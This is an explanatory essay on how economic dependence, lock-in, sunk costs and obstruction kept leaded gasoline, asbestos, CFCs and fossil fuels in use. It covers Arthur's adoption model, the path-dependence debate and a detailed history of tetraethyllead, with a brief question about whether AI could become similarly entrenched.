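# How economic dependence kept harmful technologies in use, and whether AI could do the same

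## What it means to depend on a technology known to be harmful

Leaded gasoline, asbestos, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and fossil fuels stayed in wide use for years or decades after scientists had good evidence that they did serious harm. One cause was economic dependence. While the evidence accumulated, people were building engines, houses, cooling systems and power grids that relied on these products, so giving up a product also meant changing the things that relied on it.

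Leaded gasoline is motor fuel containing tetraethyllead, a lead compound. It came into use in 1922 as a cheap way to prevent "knock", faulty burning of the fuel that could damage engines. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) reports in *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) that lead from the exhaust contaminated air, dust, soil, drinking water and crops. Lead causes heart disease, stroke and cancer, and it harms children's developing brains.

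Asbestos is a group of strong mineral fibres that conduct heat poorly and resist chemicals. Its uses include insulation, roofing shingles, water pipes and brake linings, according to PreventionWeb, a UN site on disaster risk. The fibres cause several cancers and scar the lungs, mostly in people who mine them, make products from them or work on buildings that contain them. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Asbestos* (2024) that exposure at work kills more than 200,000 people a year.

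CFCs, compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, cooled refrigerators and air conditioners and propelled the spray from aerosol cans. Earlier refrigerators used toxic gases, and leaks of one of them, methyl chloride, caused a series of fatal accidents in the 1920s, according to Elkins in *CFCs and their substitutes in stratospheric ozone depletion*. In 1928 Thomas Midgley Jr. of General Motors, who had already invented leaded gasoline, made the first CFCs as a safer replacement that was neither toxic nor flammable. But high in the atmosphere, ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart and frees chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from that light. The loss of ozone is likely to cause more skin cancer, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

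Fossil fuels (coal, oil and natural gas) supply heat, electricity and motion, and they are easy to store and carry. Burning them pollutes the air nearby and warms the climate for everyone, including people not yet born. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reports that respiratory illness from coal-fired power generation killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004, after tighter controls.

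### Dependence, lock-in and the cost of leaving

*Dependence* on a technology means that stopping its use would cause serious loss because people have built other things around it. A family living ten miles from the nearest shop, with no bus, depends on its car. ACOLA's *Locked into the car* (2018), a case study from Australia's learned academies, points out that mass adoption also brought roads, car parks and repair shops. These help keep the family dependent on the car. Dependence comes in degrees, and the technology need not be harmful. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) argues that trying to eliminate electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, because health care and international trade would break down.

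*Lock-in* is a narrower idea. It means that users keep a technology because leaving it would take too much money or effort, even though a better one exists. A typist who is sure that another keyboard layout would be faster may still stay with QWERTY, since every machine in the office has it and relearning would take months. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the word more loosely, for any path that has become extremely difficult to leave, good or bad. The narrower sense is more useful for harmful technologies, but anyone who alleges lock-in has to show that a better alternative was available. People still argue about whether there was one even for QWERTY, which dates from 1878.

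*Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the idea of lock-in across eight fields of research and found it applied to laws, official routines, skills and consumer habits as well as to pipelines and refineries. It traced the idea's use for fossil fuels to Gregory Unruh, who wrote in 2000 of "interlocking technological, institutional and social forces".

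Two kinds of cost explain much of the dependence on a harmful technology, and a household heater illustrates both. Suppose a family can choose between two heaters at $3,000 each. One costs $600 a year to run, and the other, which is also cleaner, costs $400. The family would easily choose the cleaner one. Now suppose it bought the dirtier heater last year, before the cleaner one was on the market. The $3,000 it paid is a *sunk cost*, money already spent that no later decision can recover. The $3,000 it would have to spend on the new heater is a *switching cost*, which is what a user must spend or give up to move to an alternative. At a saving of $200 a year, the new heater would take 15 years to pay for itself.

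So the family can reasonably keep the worse heater, because keeping it costs only what it takes to run, while replacing it means paying the full price of a new one as well as its running costs. Some people also keep things just because they paid a lot for them, but that is a separate reason and a mistaken one. Many switching costs are not monetary, such as lost working time and the trouble of learning a new system.

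The last term, *external harm*, means harm to people other than those who choose to make or use the technology. Suppose fumes from the family's heater drift into the house next door and make the neighbour's child cough. The family enjoys the warmth but doesn't count the cough when deciding whether to use the heater, and would decide the same way if the fumes were twice as bad. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes this as the typical pattern for new technology, with concrete, immediate benefits going to particular buyers and sellers, while the harms tend to be delayed and spread thinly across everyone.

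### Why a harmful technology stays in use

People may keep using a harmful technology because they don't know it is harmful. CFCs had been on the market for about four decades before 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland showed that these chemicals could release chlorine in the upper atmosphere. Until then, nobody had reason to give up CFCs to protect the ozone layer.

Those who profit from a technology may also hide its harm or block action on it. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century. *Social Control of Technological Risks* judges that the later dispute over whether climate change is real and important was mostly fabricated by interests that opposed controls, and that there was little true scientific disagreement.

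People may also know that a technology is harmful and be unable to stop using it easily. Researchers had realised as early as the 1950s that leaded exhaust was toxic, according to UNEP, yet 117 countries were still using leaded gasoline in 2002, when UNEP and its partners began their campaign against it. The campaign's work included investing in refinery upgrades, because refineries needed them to stop using lead.

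Only this last situation is strictly dependence, and it calls for a different remedy. More research can correct ignorance, and a court can force a company to open its files, but neither supplies a substitute such as unleaded fuel. All three situations are worse when the harm falls on people other than the buyer, who then has little reason to look for the damage, doubt the seller's assurances or pay to switch.

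Real cases mix the three. In the campaign against leaded gasoline, UNEP and its partners had to pay for refineries and also overcome resistance from local oil dealers and lead producers. Individual motives can be just as hard to separate. Midgley used to smear tetraethyllead on his hands to prove it was safe, and later came down with severe lead poisoning. This looks like a salesman's trick, but he may have believed his own sales talk, and we can't tell from the anecdote alone.

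Obstruction and dependence are especially easy to confuse, because a company that wants to stop a ban has good reason to say that its customers cannot manage without the product, and this may be true. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists "no acceptable alternatives" among the standard claims that advocates of regulation have to overcome. These advocates often lose the first round or two, then gain ground as engineers show that controls are feasible at moderate cost. A claim that society "depended" on a technology therefore proves little by itself. Working out how much of a delay came from dependence requires evidence from that case about what the firms knew and when, whether a substitute was on sale and at what price, and how users fared once the product was gone.

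### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the best-known account of why a technology's harms tend to become clear only once it is hard to change, a problem called the *dilemma of control*. As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change it. These two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its effects to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling (2018), *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

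Collingridge used the car as his example. In 1908 its makers could easily have changed the design or the rules of use, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in gasoline or the effects on social life. Those effects are now well known but hard to change.

In between, the technology becomes entrenched. As it spreads, other technologies come to rely on it and it on them, so that changing one means changing many. Croy explains entrenchment this way, as do Liebert and Schmidt (2010) in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the late stage differently, saying that groups with an interest in the technology's survival have gathered around it and obstruct control. Both happen, but the first is dependence and the second is obstruction, and a regulator cannot tell from the short form of the dilemma which of them is in the way.

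Of the four technologies, CFCs fit the dilemma closely, since the harm worked through a chemical process that nobody had identified when the industry was growing. Asbestos fits in one respect, because the diseases take so long to develop that much of the evidence arrives when the material is already in the walls. Leaded gasoline fits less well, because workers at tetraethyllead factories began to die not long after the fuel went on sale. UNEP counts two deaths in Ohio, four in Delaware and five in New Jersey. These workers handled the concentrated additive, so their deaths did not prove that exhaust fumes would hurt the public, but they were a strong early warning.

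A more general objection is that a new technology need not carry a new kind of risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over the previous forty years involved substances and energy flows that scientists already understood, even when the machines that released them were new. On this view, the hard cases are those in which scientists must first discover how the harm comes about, as with smog, acid rain and ozone loss. Croy objects instead that the choice is seldom as stark as Collingridge made it, because most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, and prediction improves by degrees. Liebert and Schmidt add that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" or "late".

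Despite these objections, the dilemma still describes a strong tendency, though not a law. Collingridge did not consider it a law either. He spent much effort on ways to keep technologies correctable, work that Genus and Stirling think most people who cite the dilemma neglect.

### What "withdrawal" can mean

Withdrawing a technology can mean banning new production or sales, ending its use, or removing what people have already installed. When sales of leaded gasoline end, its use ends soon after, because drivers burn whatever is left in the tank. Products that last can stay in use for decades after a ban on new production or sales.

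CFCs are an example of the first gap. The United States stopped producing them at the end of 1995, but the ban still allowed limited use of recycled and stockpiled CFCs, according to the US government explainer *What are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs)?*. A ban can also have exemptions from the start. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that restricts ozone-depleting chemicals, does not limit those that factories use as raw material for other chemicals. Its drafters assumed that only about 0.5% of that material would leak out. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that industrial emissions are still delaying the ozone layer's recovery.

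With asbestos, the larger gap is between ending its use and removing it. More than 50 countries have banned its use, according to the WHO, but these bans don't remove the asbestos already in buildings, such as a roof installed forty years earlier. Builders, maintenance workers and demolition crews can still breathe in the fibres, and removing the material is itself dangerous without protection. Any comparison of how quickly two technologies disappeared therefore has to use the same endpoint for both, either the end of use or full removal.

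The harm can continue even after people completely stop using the technology. People fall ill from asbestos many years after their last exposure. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a forecast that Antarctic ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2066 if current policies stay in place.

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same questions, though people are still working out its harms. Firms and public services are now building it into their work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone expected that AI might cause changes that no group could later reverse, however motivated, knowledgeable and well resourced it was. If a serious harm became clear after AI had been widely built into this work, could its users stop, and in which of the three senses? Would stopping be easier or harder for them than it was for the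 users of lead, asbestos, CFCs and coal?

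## Why leaving a technology costs more as its use spreads

The dilemma of control describes technologies that become harder to change as they spread. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled one reason for this in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Many technologies have *increasing returns to adoption*, which means they become more attractive to the next buyer as more people use them. This happens because makers learn from experience and improve the product. Users also gain from having what everyone else has, as when a railway lays track that its neighbours' trains can run on. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive because engineers use the best dam sites first.

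### Arthur's model

Arthur imagined two technologies, A and B, that do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each must choose A or B and then keep it. Half the buyers are type R, who prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B. The order in which they arrive depends on small accidents of timing, so nobody can predict which type will come next. Each buyer chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, including the benefit from everyone who has already bought it.

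With made-up numbers, the payoffs might be:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1 for each earlier buyer of A | 8 + 0.1 for each earlier buyer of B |
| Type S | 7 + 0.1 for each earlier buyer of A | 9 + 0.1 for each earlier buyer of B |

The first buyers follow their own tastes. Once 60 people have bought A and 50 have bought B, a type S buyer would get a payoff of 13 from A and 14 from B, and so still chooses B. If 75 people have bought A and B's total is still 50, the same buyer would get 14.5 from A and 14 from B, and so chooses A.

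To find the turning point, let *a* and *b* be the numbers of people who have already bought A and B. Type S chooses A when

7 + 0.1*a* > 9 + 0.1*b*, which means when *a* − *b* > 20.

Lock-in therefore depends on A's lead over B, not on the size of the market. Type S buyers prefer B by 2 (9 − 7), and each earlier buyer of a technology adds a benefit of 0.1, so they choose A once it leads by more than 20 buyers (2 ÷ 0.1). Type R buyers already prefer A, so every new buyer then chooses A, which widens its lead and locks it in. By the same arithmetic, B locks in if it leads by more than 20.

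Until then, the lead rises and falls at random, as in a coin-tossing game. The mathematical summary *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* explains why the lead must eventually reach one limit or the other if buyers keep coming. With these numbers, that takes about 400 buyers on average, and the winner then has only about 53% of the market. A small early lead greatly improves a technology's chances. If A happened to start with a lead of 10, it would win about three times in four.

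This result depends on every extra user adding the same benefit. Arthur pointed out in an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), that both technologies can survive if the benefit levels off. He also gave a real example: two kinds of cotton-spinning machine divided the market up to the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different qualities of raw cotton.

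### If the leading technology turns out to be harmful

Suppose A has locked in, and people then discover that it harms each buyer who uses it by an amount *h*. A type R buyer now gets 10 − *h* + 0.1*a* from A and 8 + 0.1*b* from B, and will give up A only if *h* is greater than 2 + 0.1(*a* − *b*), where *a* − *b* is A's lead. A type S buyer will give up A only if *h* is greater than 0.1(*a* − *b*) − 2.

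| A's lead | Harm that turns type S away from A | Harm that turns type R away from A |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | more than 0 | more than 4 |
| 100 | more than 8 | more than 12 |
| 200 | more than 18 | more than 22 |

Once A has a lead of 200, even a harm of 15 changes nobody's choice, although that is more than A was worth to either type before anyone else used it (10 to type R and 7 to type S). The buyers are choosing sensibly, because B has so few users that it is the worse choice for each of them even after counting A's harm.

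If the harm falls on other people, as the fumes from the family's heater do, the buyer's payoff doesn't include it, so new buyers choose A whether the harm is 5 or 5,000.

A government could make buyers take the harm into account by taxing A, but the tax would have to exceed the same thresholds. A tax of 5 would turn every new buyer away from A at a lead of 20, but at a lead of 200 it would only raise money. This is why Arthur concluded that standard taxes and subsidies cannot easily undo lock-in. At a lead of 200, a tax above 22 would make all new buyers choose B. A's lead would then shrink with every sale, and so would the tax needed to keep buyers away from A. A government that waits therefore needs a stronger measure, but it may not need it for long.

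The model covers only new buyers. In it, owners of A never switch, so people who bought A before the tax keep using it until it wears out. Working out whether they should replace it sooner requires a separate calculation.

### When it pays to keep old equipment

An owner who wants to save money, like the family that kept its dirtier heater, keeps an old machine as long as running it costs less than buying and running a replacement. Suppose the old machine costs $30 a year to run and does $40 of harm a year to other people. A cleaner one would cost $45 a year, including its purchase price spread over its working life, and would do them no harm.

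The owner keeps the old machine because it costs them $30 a year and the alternative costs $45. But the old machine costs society as a whole $70 a year, so society loses $25 a year when the owner keeps it. A charge of more than $15 a year on the old machine would make the owner switch, even if the charge were less than the harm the machine does.

The price the owner paid for the old machine is a sunk cost, so it does not affect the decision to keep or replace it. A first-time buyer would still have to pay that price. If it works out at $20 a year, the dirty machine would cost a new buyer $50 a year in total and the clean one $45, so the buyer picks the clean one. Sales of an old technology can therefore stop while its owners sensibly go on using it for years.

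The economic historian Douglas Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it ends when the old equipment wears out. Path dependence can last much longer when the equipment has to fit other equipment. The standard railway gauge (the distance between the rails) comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle in England. More than half of the world's railway routes still have that gauge, although engineers have usually favoured a wider one and none of the track or rolling stock from the early nineteenth century is still in use. Railways almost never replace all their track and trains at once, so each new piece has to fit the old ones.

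### The sunk-cost fallacy

Keeping a machine just because it cost a lot is a mistake called the *sunk-cost fallacy*. One way to tell it from the rule above is to ask whether the owner would still keep the machine if it had been a gift. An owner following the rule would make the same choice, so one who would replace the gift is trying not to "waste" the purchase price.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether people use something more when they have paid more for it. They randomly charged the first 60 people who came to buy season tickets at a university theatre in Ohio either the full $15 or a price discounted by $2 or $7. They then left out six people who had come as couples. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Everyone could see the same plays at no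 further cost, so the price they had paid should have made no difference. The evidence is modest, since each group had fewer than 20 people and there was no significant difference in the second half of the season.

Their questionnaires found larger effects. In one, students imagined running an airline that had nearly finished a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a rival brought out a better one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last $1 million to finish the project. When the company had spent nothing, only 10 of 60 would put $1 million into such a plane. The comparison does not isolate the fallacy, because the first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million and the second group could not. That is a real advantage, and an owner of old equipment has the same kind.

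Another of their questions is closer to replacing equipment early. Students imagined that they owned a printing company and had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A bankrupt competitor then offered them a much better press for $10,000. Of those who had bought trucks, 77% would take the offer, compared with 53% of those who had bought a press. Some of the press buyers explained that they already had a good new press that had cost a lot.

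Knowing about the sunk cost fallacy may not help much. Arkes and Blumer asked students which ski trip they would take if they had already paid $100 for one and $50 for another that they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the $100 trip, and the share was about the same for students who had learned about sunk costs that semester and students who had never taken economics.

People who want to keep a technology in use can exploit this. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who explained in 1981 that the trick was to start building plants before opponents noticed. By the time they protested, there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer treat this as a plan to exploit irrational thinking, but it could also work on a perfectly rational government, because finishing a mostly built plant may be cheaper than starting on something else.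 Heavy early investment thus makes a technology harder to stop both by encouraging irrational thinking and by reducing the cost left to pay. An observer who knows only that a plant stayed open cannot tell which of the two was responsible.

### How common is avoidable lock-in?

*Path dependence* is the general name for the way earlier choices limit or shape later ones. Nobody denies that it exists. Economists disagree about how often it leaves people with a worse technology when they could have had a better one. The main critics are the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, which came out in 1995, they separate three degrees:

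- *First-degree* path dependence means that an earlier choice still has effects, but nobody loses by it. They put the owner who keeps a working old machine in this group.
- *Second-degree* path dependence means that the choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known that when they made it.
- *Third-degree* path dependence means that people had, or still have, a practical way to do better, know about it, and fail to take it. This is avoidable lock-in.

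Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two are very common. They think avoidable lock-in is rare in markets, because if a change would be worth more than it costs, those who would gain have a reason to pay for it.

They make the point with another of Arthur's examples, in which all buyers have the same tastes. A starts out worth 10 and B only 4, but for every ten buyers who choose it, A's value rises by 1 and B's by 3. Each buyer in turn chooses A, because A is better at that moment. Yet 100 buyers who all choose A get a total value of 1,450, and they would have got 1,750 if they had all chosen B. Now suppose, as Arthur's model does not, that a company owns B, perhaps through a patent. It could pay the first 20 buyers to take B, at a cost of little more than 90. After that B would be at least as good as A, and the company could recover the money by charging later buyers more.

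Liebowitz and Margolis found support in the history of home video. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In 1977 a rival format, VHS, went on sale with a longer recording time. Despite Beta's early lead, VHS was outselling it by more than two to one in the United States by the middle of 1979. Tests of picture quality found no consistent advantage for Beta.

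The best-known example on the other side is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Its inventor, Christopher Sholes, arranged the keys to stop the moving parts of an early typewriter from jamming. By the 1890s other designs had solved that problem, and some had a more sensible layout. But typing schools had first taught touch typing on QWERTY, so offices bought the machines typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists could not easily relearn, so manufacturers adopted QWERTY. David concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system", citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout made up the cost of retraining within ten days.

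In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. According to a critics' account on Yarchive, an archive of online posts, the Navy compared the Dvorak typists' speeds on their first and last days, but averaged the QWERTY typists' speeds over their first four and last four days. That would make the QWERTY group's improvement look smaller than it was. Other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6% at most, which would hardly justify retraining. However, Puffert points out that they never answered David's account of how typing schools helped QWERTY win. It is therefore plausible that an early accident led to QWERTY's win, but QWERTY is a poor example of people being stuck with something much worse.

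David thought the focus on one keyboard missed the point. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (2000), he objected that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined avoidable lock-in so that it could hardly ever happen. They count a case only if the gains from switching would exceed all the money and effort required, including the effort of finding each other and reaching an agreement. Rational people in that position would already have switched. The rarity of such cases therefore follows from the definition and is little evidence of how well markets work.

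David also thought the definition left out real losses. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he gave the example of the "millennium bug", the fault in old software that could not handle dates after 1999, which he had estimated would likely cost $300 billion to fix. Some of that bill came from earlier choices, and a fair account has to include it, even though each repair was worth making at the time and so, on one view, nothing was inefficient. This seems right, although it is hard to work out how much of the bill people could have avoided, since that requires knowing how the software would have developed otherwise.

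### Does the objection hold when other people bear the harm?

People who choose a keyboard or a video recorder bear most of the consequences themselves, unlike people who choose lead, asbestos, CFCs or coal. If the Dvorak keyboard really saved typists a lot of time, typists or their employers would benefit from switching, and somebody could make money by helping them do it.

In the example of the old machine, the owner would lose $15 a year by switching and the neighbours would gain $40. If the neighbours paid the owner any amount between those two figures, both sides would be better off. A single neighbour might well make such a deal, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. But if the same $40 were spread over a thousand people, each would lose only four cents a year. If learning about the harm and taking part in a deal took each of them even three cents' worth of effort, the total would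 be $30, which is more than the $25 the deal would create. Each of them would also prefer to let the others pay. As a result, the machine stays in use even though everyone involved is behaving sensibly.

The company that owns the better technology cannot easily solve this either. In Arthur's second example, the company could afford to pay early buyers because later buyers would pay more for a product that was better for them. If the product's main advantage is that it does less harm to strangers, customers have little reason to pay extra for it, and the company may never recover what it paid the early buyers.

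Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that people sometimes cannot organise, and that some of those affected by a choice may not be born yet. They answer that losses give people a reason to look for better arrangements, and that a problem that private action cannot solve may not be solvable any other way. The first answer is weak when the harm falls on outsiders, because the people who bear the losses often don't know about them or cannot act, and people not yet born can't pay anyone to stop causing the harm.

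The second answer leaves out government. Liebowitz and Margolis took their idea of a "remediable" mistake from the economist Oliver Williamson, but David points out that they omitted Williamson's distinction between private and public remedies. If a law could fix the thousand neighbours' case for $5 a year in administration, society would gain $20 a year. The lock-in would then be avoidable, even though no private deal could end it. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), who extended Arthur's model, likewise argue that lock-in ends only when a third force, beyond the market and the technology itself, disrupts it.

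So the objection is a good one for products whose users bear the costs, but much weaker for the technologies in this history. Liebowitz and Margolis are still right that anyone who alleges a market failure should have to name a specific policy whose benefits would exceed all its costs. A large external harm is not enough to meet that test. If the clean machine cost $75 a year instead of $45, society would do better to keep the old one and put up with the harm, which together cost $70. Whether a switch is worthwhile can therefore depend on the price of the substitute, which may change a great deal while people are arguing about the harm.

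## How engines and refineries came to depend on leaded gasoline

In 1921 engineers at General Motors (GM) knew several ways to stop a car engine from knocking, and tetraethyllead was the cheapest. Knocking limits how efficient a gasoline engine can be. In each cylinder, a piston draws in fuel and air and squeezes them, a spark ignites the mixture, and the burning gas drives the piston down. The greater this squeezing, or *compression*, the more work the engine gets from the same fuel.

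Above a certain compression, however, the gasoline of the time burned in violent bursts, sixty or seventy times faster than it should. Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, described the problem at a government conference on leaded gasoline (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925). Each burst heated the cylinder walls, which made the next one more likely. The driver heard the bursts as a knock. A fuel's *octane* rating measures how well it resists knocking, so high-octane fuel allows higher compression. Kettering thought such fuel would let carmakers build engines at least 50% more efficient.

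GM's benchmark was gasoline containing 40% benzene, a liquid made from coal. About 3% iodine worked equally well, but iodine was scarce and corrosive. So did 2% aniline, but it smelled so bad that Midgley, who led the search, doubted people would accept it even if it doubled their mileage. In December 1921 his team tried tetraethyllead and needed only about one-thirteenth of 1%, or a few grams per gallon. That amount cost about a penny, according to *ETHYL*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive.

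The small dose also had a commercial advantage, because a company could sell the additive to every refiner without refining any gasoline itself. Midgley calculated in 1923 that GM could capture a fifth of the gasoline market and make 3 cents a gallon, about $36 million a year. In 1924 GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, which later became Exxon, formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. DuPont, a chemical company that owned part of GM, manufactured it.

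### The warnings and the conference of 1925

In 1922, scientists at MIT, Harvard and Yale warned Kettering and Midgley about leaded gasoline. Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked with tetraethyllead for years, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". The US Public Health Service asked whether it might threaten public health. Midgley replied in December that the company had seriously considered the question, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". Public sales began in February 1923.

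The deaths of workers who made the additive became front-page news in October 1924, when five men at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey died within a week. Other workers became violent or snatched at imaginary insects. No government agency kept a count. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, counted 11 deaths and 149 poisonings at three companies' plants by May 1925. Kovarik's figures for these plants total at least 19 deaths.

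New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline. New York State banned only the concentrated additive, so a driver who filled up legally in Buffalo would break the law by entering New York City.

The companies could cite one reassuring study, in which the US Bureau of Mines had exposed animals to exhaust from leaded fuel. The bureau's contract let GM control when the results came out. The bureau reported that the danger of lead building up in the streets was "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial disease, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust accumulate.

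Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who headed the Public Health Service, held a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925, shortly after Ethyl had suspended sales. He told the participants that no federal law allowed him to restrict leaded gasoline, even if it proved harmful.

Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl and its owners, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that might make each gallon of gasoline go 50% further. He thought it would be a blunder to give up the additive out of fear, and that only proof of harm should stop its use. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, answered that the companies had asked him to investigate three years earlier and then dropped the matter. Henderson believed they should stop selling the additive until somebody had investigated it.

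Hamilton asked the chemists to find an alternative to lead. She reminded them that British factories had coated the fabric of warplanes with a solvent that killed 12 workers. British chemists found a substitute in 1917, during the war, when aircraft were desperately scarce. American lead workers had already died in similar numbers, and the United States faced no such emergency.

The conference asked Cumming to appoint a committee of experts and endorsed Ethyl's decision to suspend sales. An earlier draft would have called for sales to stop until the committee reported. Howard said his side was inclined to agree but objected "most strenuously" to the conference saying so.

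The committee had only a few months. It reviewed a study of garage and filling-station workers in which some had damaged red blood cells but none had obvious lead poisoning. To estimate what the public would breathe, it relied on a test at Ethyl's laboratory in which 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use might bring dangers that such a short study could not reveal. It urged that the research continue, but independent research then stalled for about forty years.

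In Collingridge's terms this was the early stage, since sales had stopped and few cars needed the fuel. Lead was already known to be poisonous, but nobody had proved that the exhaust would harm the public, and by Howard's standard the lack of proof was reason enough to let sales resume.

### What GM knew about alternatives

In April 1925 Midgley told the American Chemical Society that tetraethyllead was "the only material available" for preventing engine knock. Kettering, more careful at the conference a month later, acknowledged that alcohols and compounds like benzene also prevented knock, but said they did not solve the problem for the great volume of ordinary gasoline.

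Both men knew much more about alternatives than they told these audiences. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) drew on company files that became public in 1991. In October 1921 Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on gasoline with 30% alcohol, and praised the fuel to other engineers when he arrived. Five months after the lead discovery, he wrote to Kettering that "unquestionably alcohol is the fuel of the future". He also advised Navy fliers planning a Pacific crossing not to risk leaded fuel, which still caused trouble with spark plugs and valves, and suggested a blend of gasoline, benzene and alcohol instead.

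Four months after the conference, Howard wrote to Kettering that benzene blends prevented knock as well as leaded gasoline did, or better. Standard Oil's own blend was so well established around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it.

GM had planned to use lead temporarily, until alcohol replaced gasoline. Geologists expected American oil to run short within a few decades, and high-compression engines would be easier to switch to alcohol when that happened. Then drillers found more oil and lead became very profitable, so the companies lost interest in alcohol.

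Alcohol and benzene, the alternatives to lead, may have been too scarce to supply the whole country at once. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline in 1925. A blend with 10% alcohol would have required 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol, about twelve times what distillers made for industry in 1921. Prohibition also made alcohol hard to get, even for experiments. One of Midgley's colleagues calculated that all the coal mined in the United States in 1920 could supply only about 900 million gallons of benzene.

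The cost of alcohol is also uncertain. Ford, a competitor of GM, relayed a report that alcohol cost between 10 and 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol in a gallon of 10% blend would cost 1 to 2 cents and replace a tenth of a gallon of gasoline, so alcohol might have been as cheap as lead. But Midgley had estimated that alcohol from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon, or 20 cents per gallon of blend.

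The claim that no substitute existed was therefore false, though perhaps no single substitute could yet match lead's price across the country. None needed to in 1925, because leaded gasoline was itself a new product and refiners could have expanded several alternatives over the same years in which they expanded lead. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes the choice of lead partly to ignorance of its dangers, but the letters of 1922 make that hard to believe of the people who made the choice.

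### How the dependence grew

Kettering had told the conference that carmakers could not change their engines until drivers could buy a suitable fuel everywhere. Leaded gasoline soon became that fuel. Between 1930 and 1976 about 90% of American gasoline contained lead, according to Kovarik. Carmakers could therefore design engines for high-octane gasoline, and such engines run poorly on lower-octane fuel.

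Refiners had little reason to raise octane without lead. They could have installed equipment that rearranges the molecules in gasoline into forms that resist knocking, but a penny's worth of lead achieved the same result. Many small refineries still lacked this equipment in the early 1980s. Some older engines also needed a little lead to keep their valve seats, the rings that the valves close against, from wearing away.

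By the 1960s, the users of leaded gasoline depended on it in a way that they had not in 1925. But lead also stayed in use because most of the research on its safety came from people paid by the industry.

The most important was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, who also ran a university laboratory named after Kettering. Kehoe argued that people had always had lead in their bodies and could get rid of it, and that it did no harm to adults below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. He set that level after experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed lead for months or years. A Public Health Service official called it "extremely unusual in medical research" for one small group to do all the work on a subject.

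The first serious challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who was trying to work out the age of the Earth from the lead in meteorites. Patterson found that lead from everyday life kept contaminating the samples, and realised that earlier researchers had mistaken this modern contamination for the natural level. If so, Kehoe's observation that everyone had lead in their body showed only that everyone had been breathing and eating it.

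In 1965 Patterson published an estimate that the northern hemisphere's air held 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper, recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding, and oil-industry members of a university board pressed for his dismissal. Later work on Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment supported his findings.

Patterson had shown that the exposure was unnatural, but not how much harm it did. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured lead in the teeth of 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth record past exposure better than blood does. Children with more lead did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers adjusted for social class and other factors. A scientist who worked with the lead industry accused Needleman of manipulating the data. Advisers to the US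 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed the accusation, and a second inquiry in the 1990s also cleared him.

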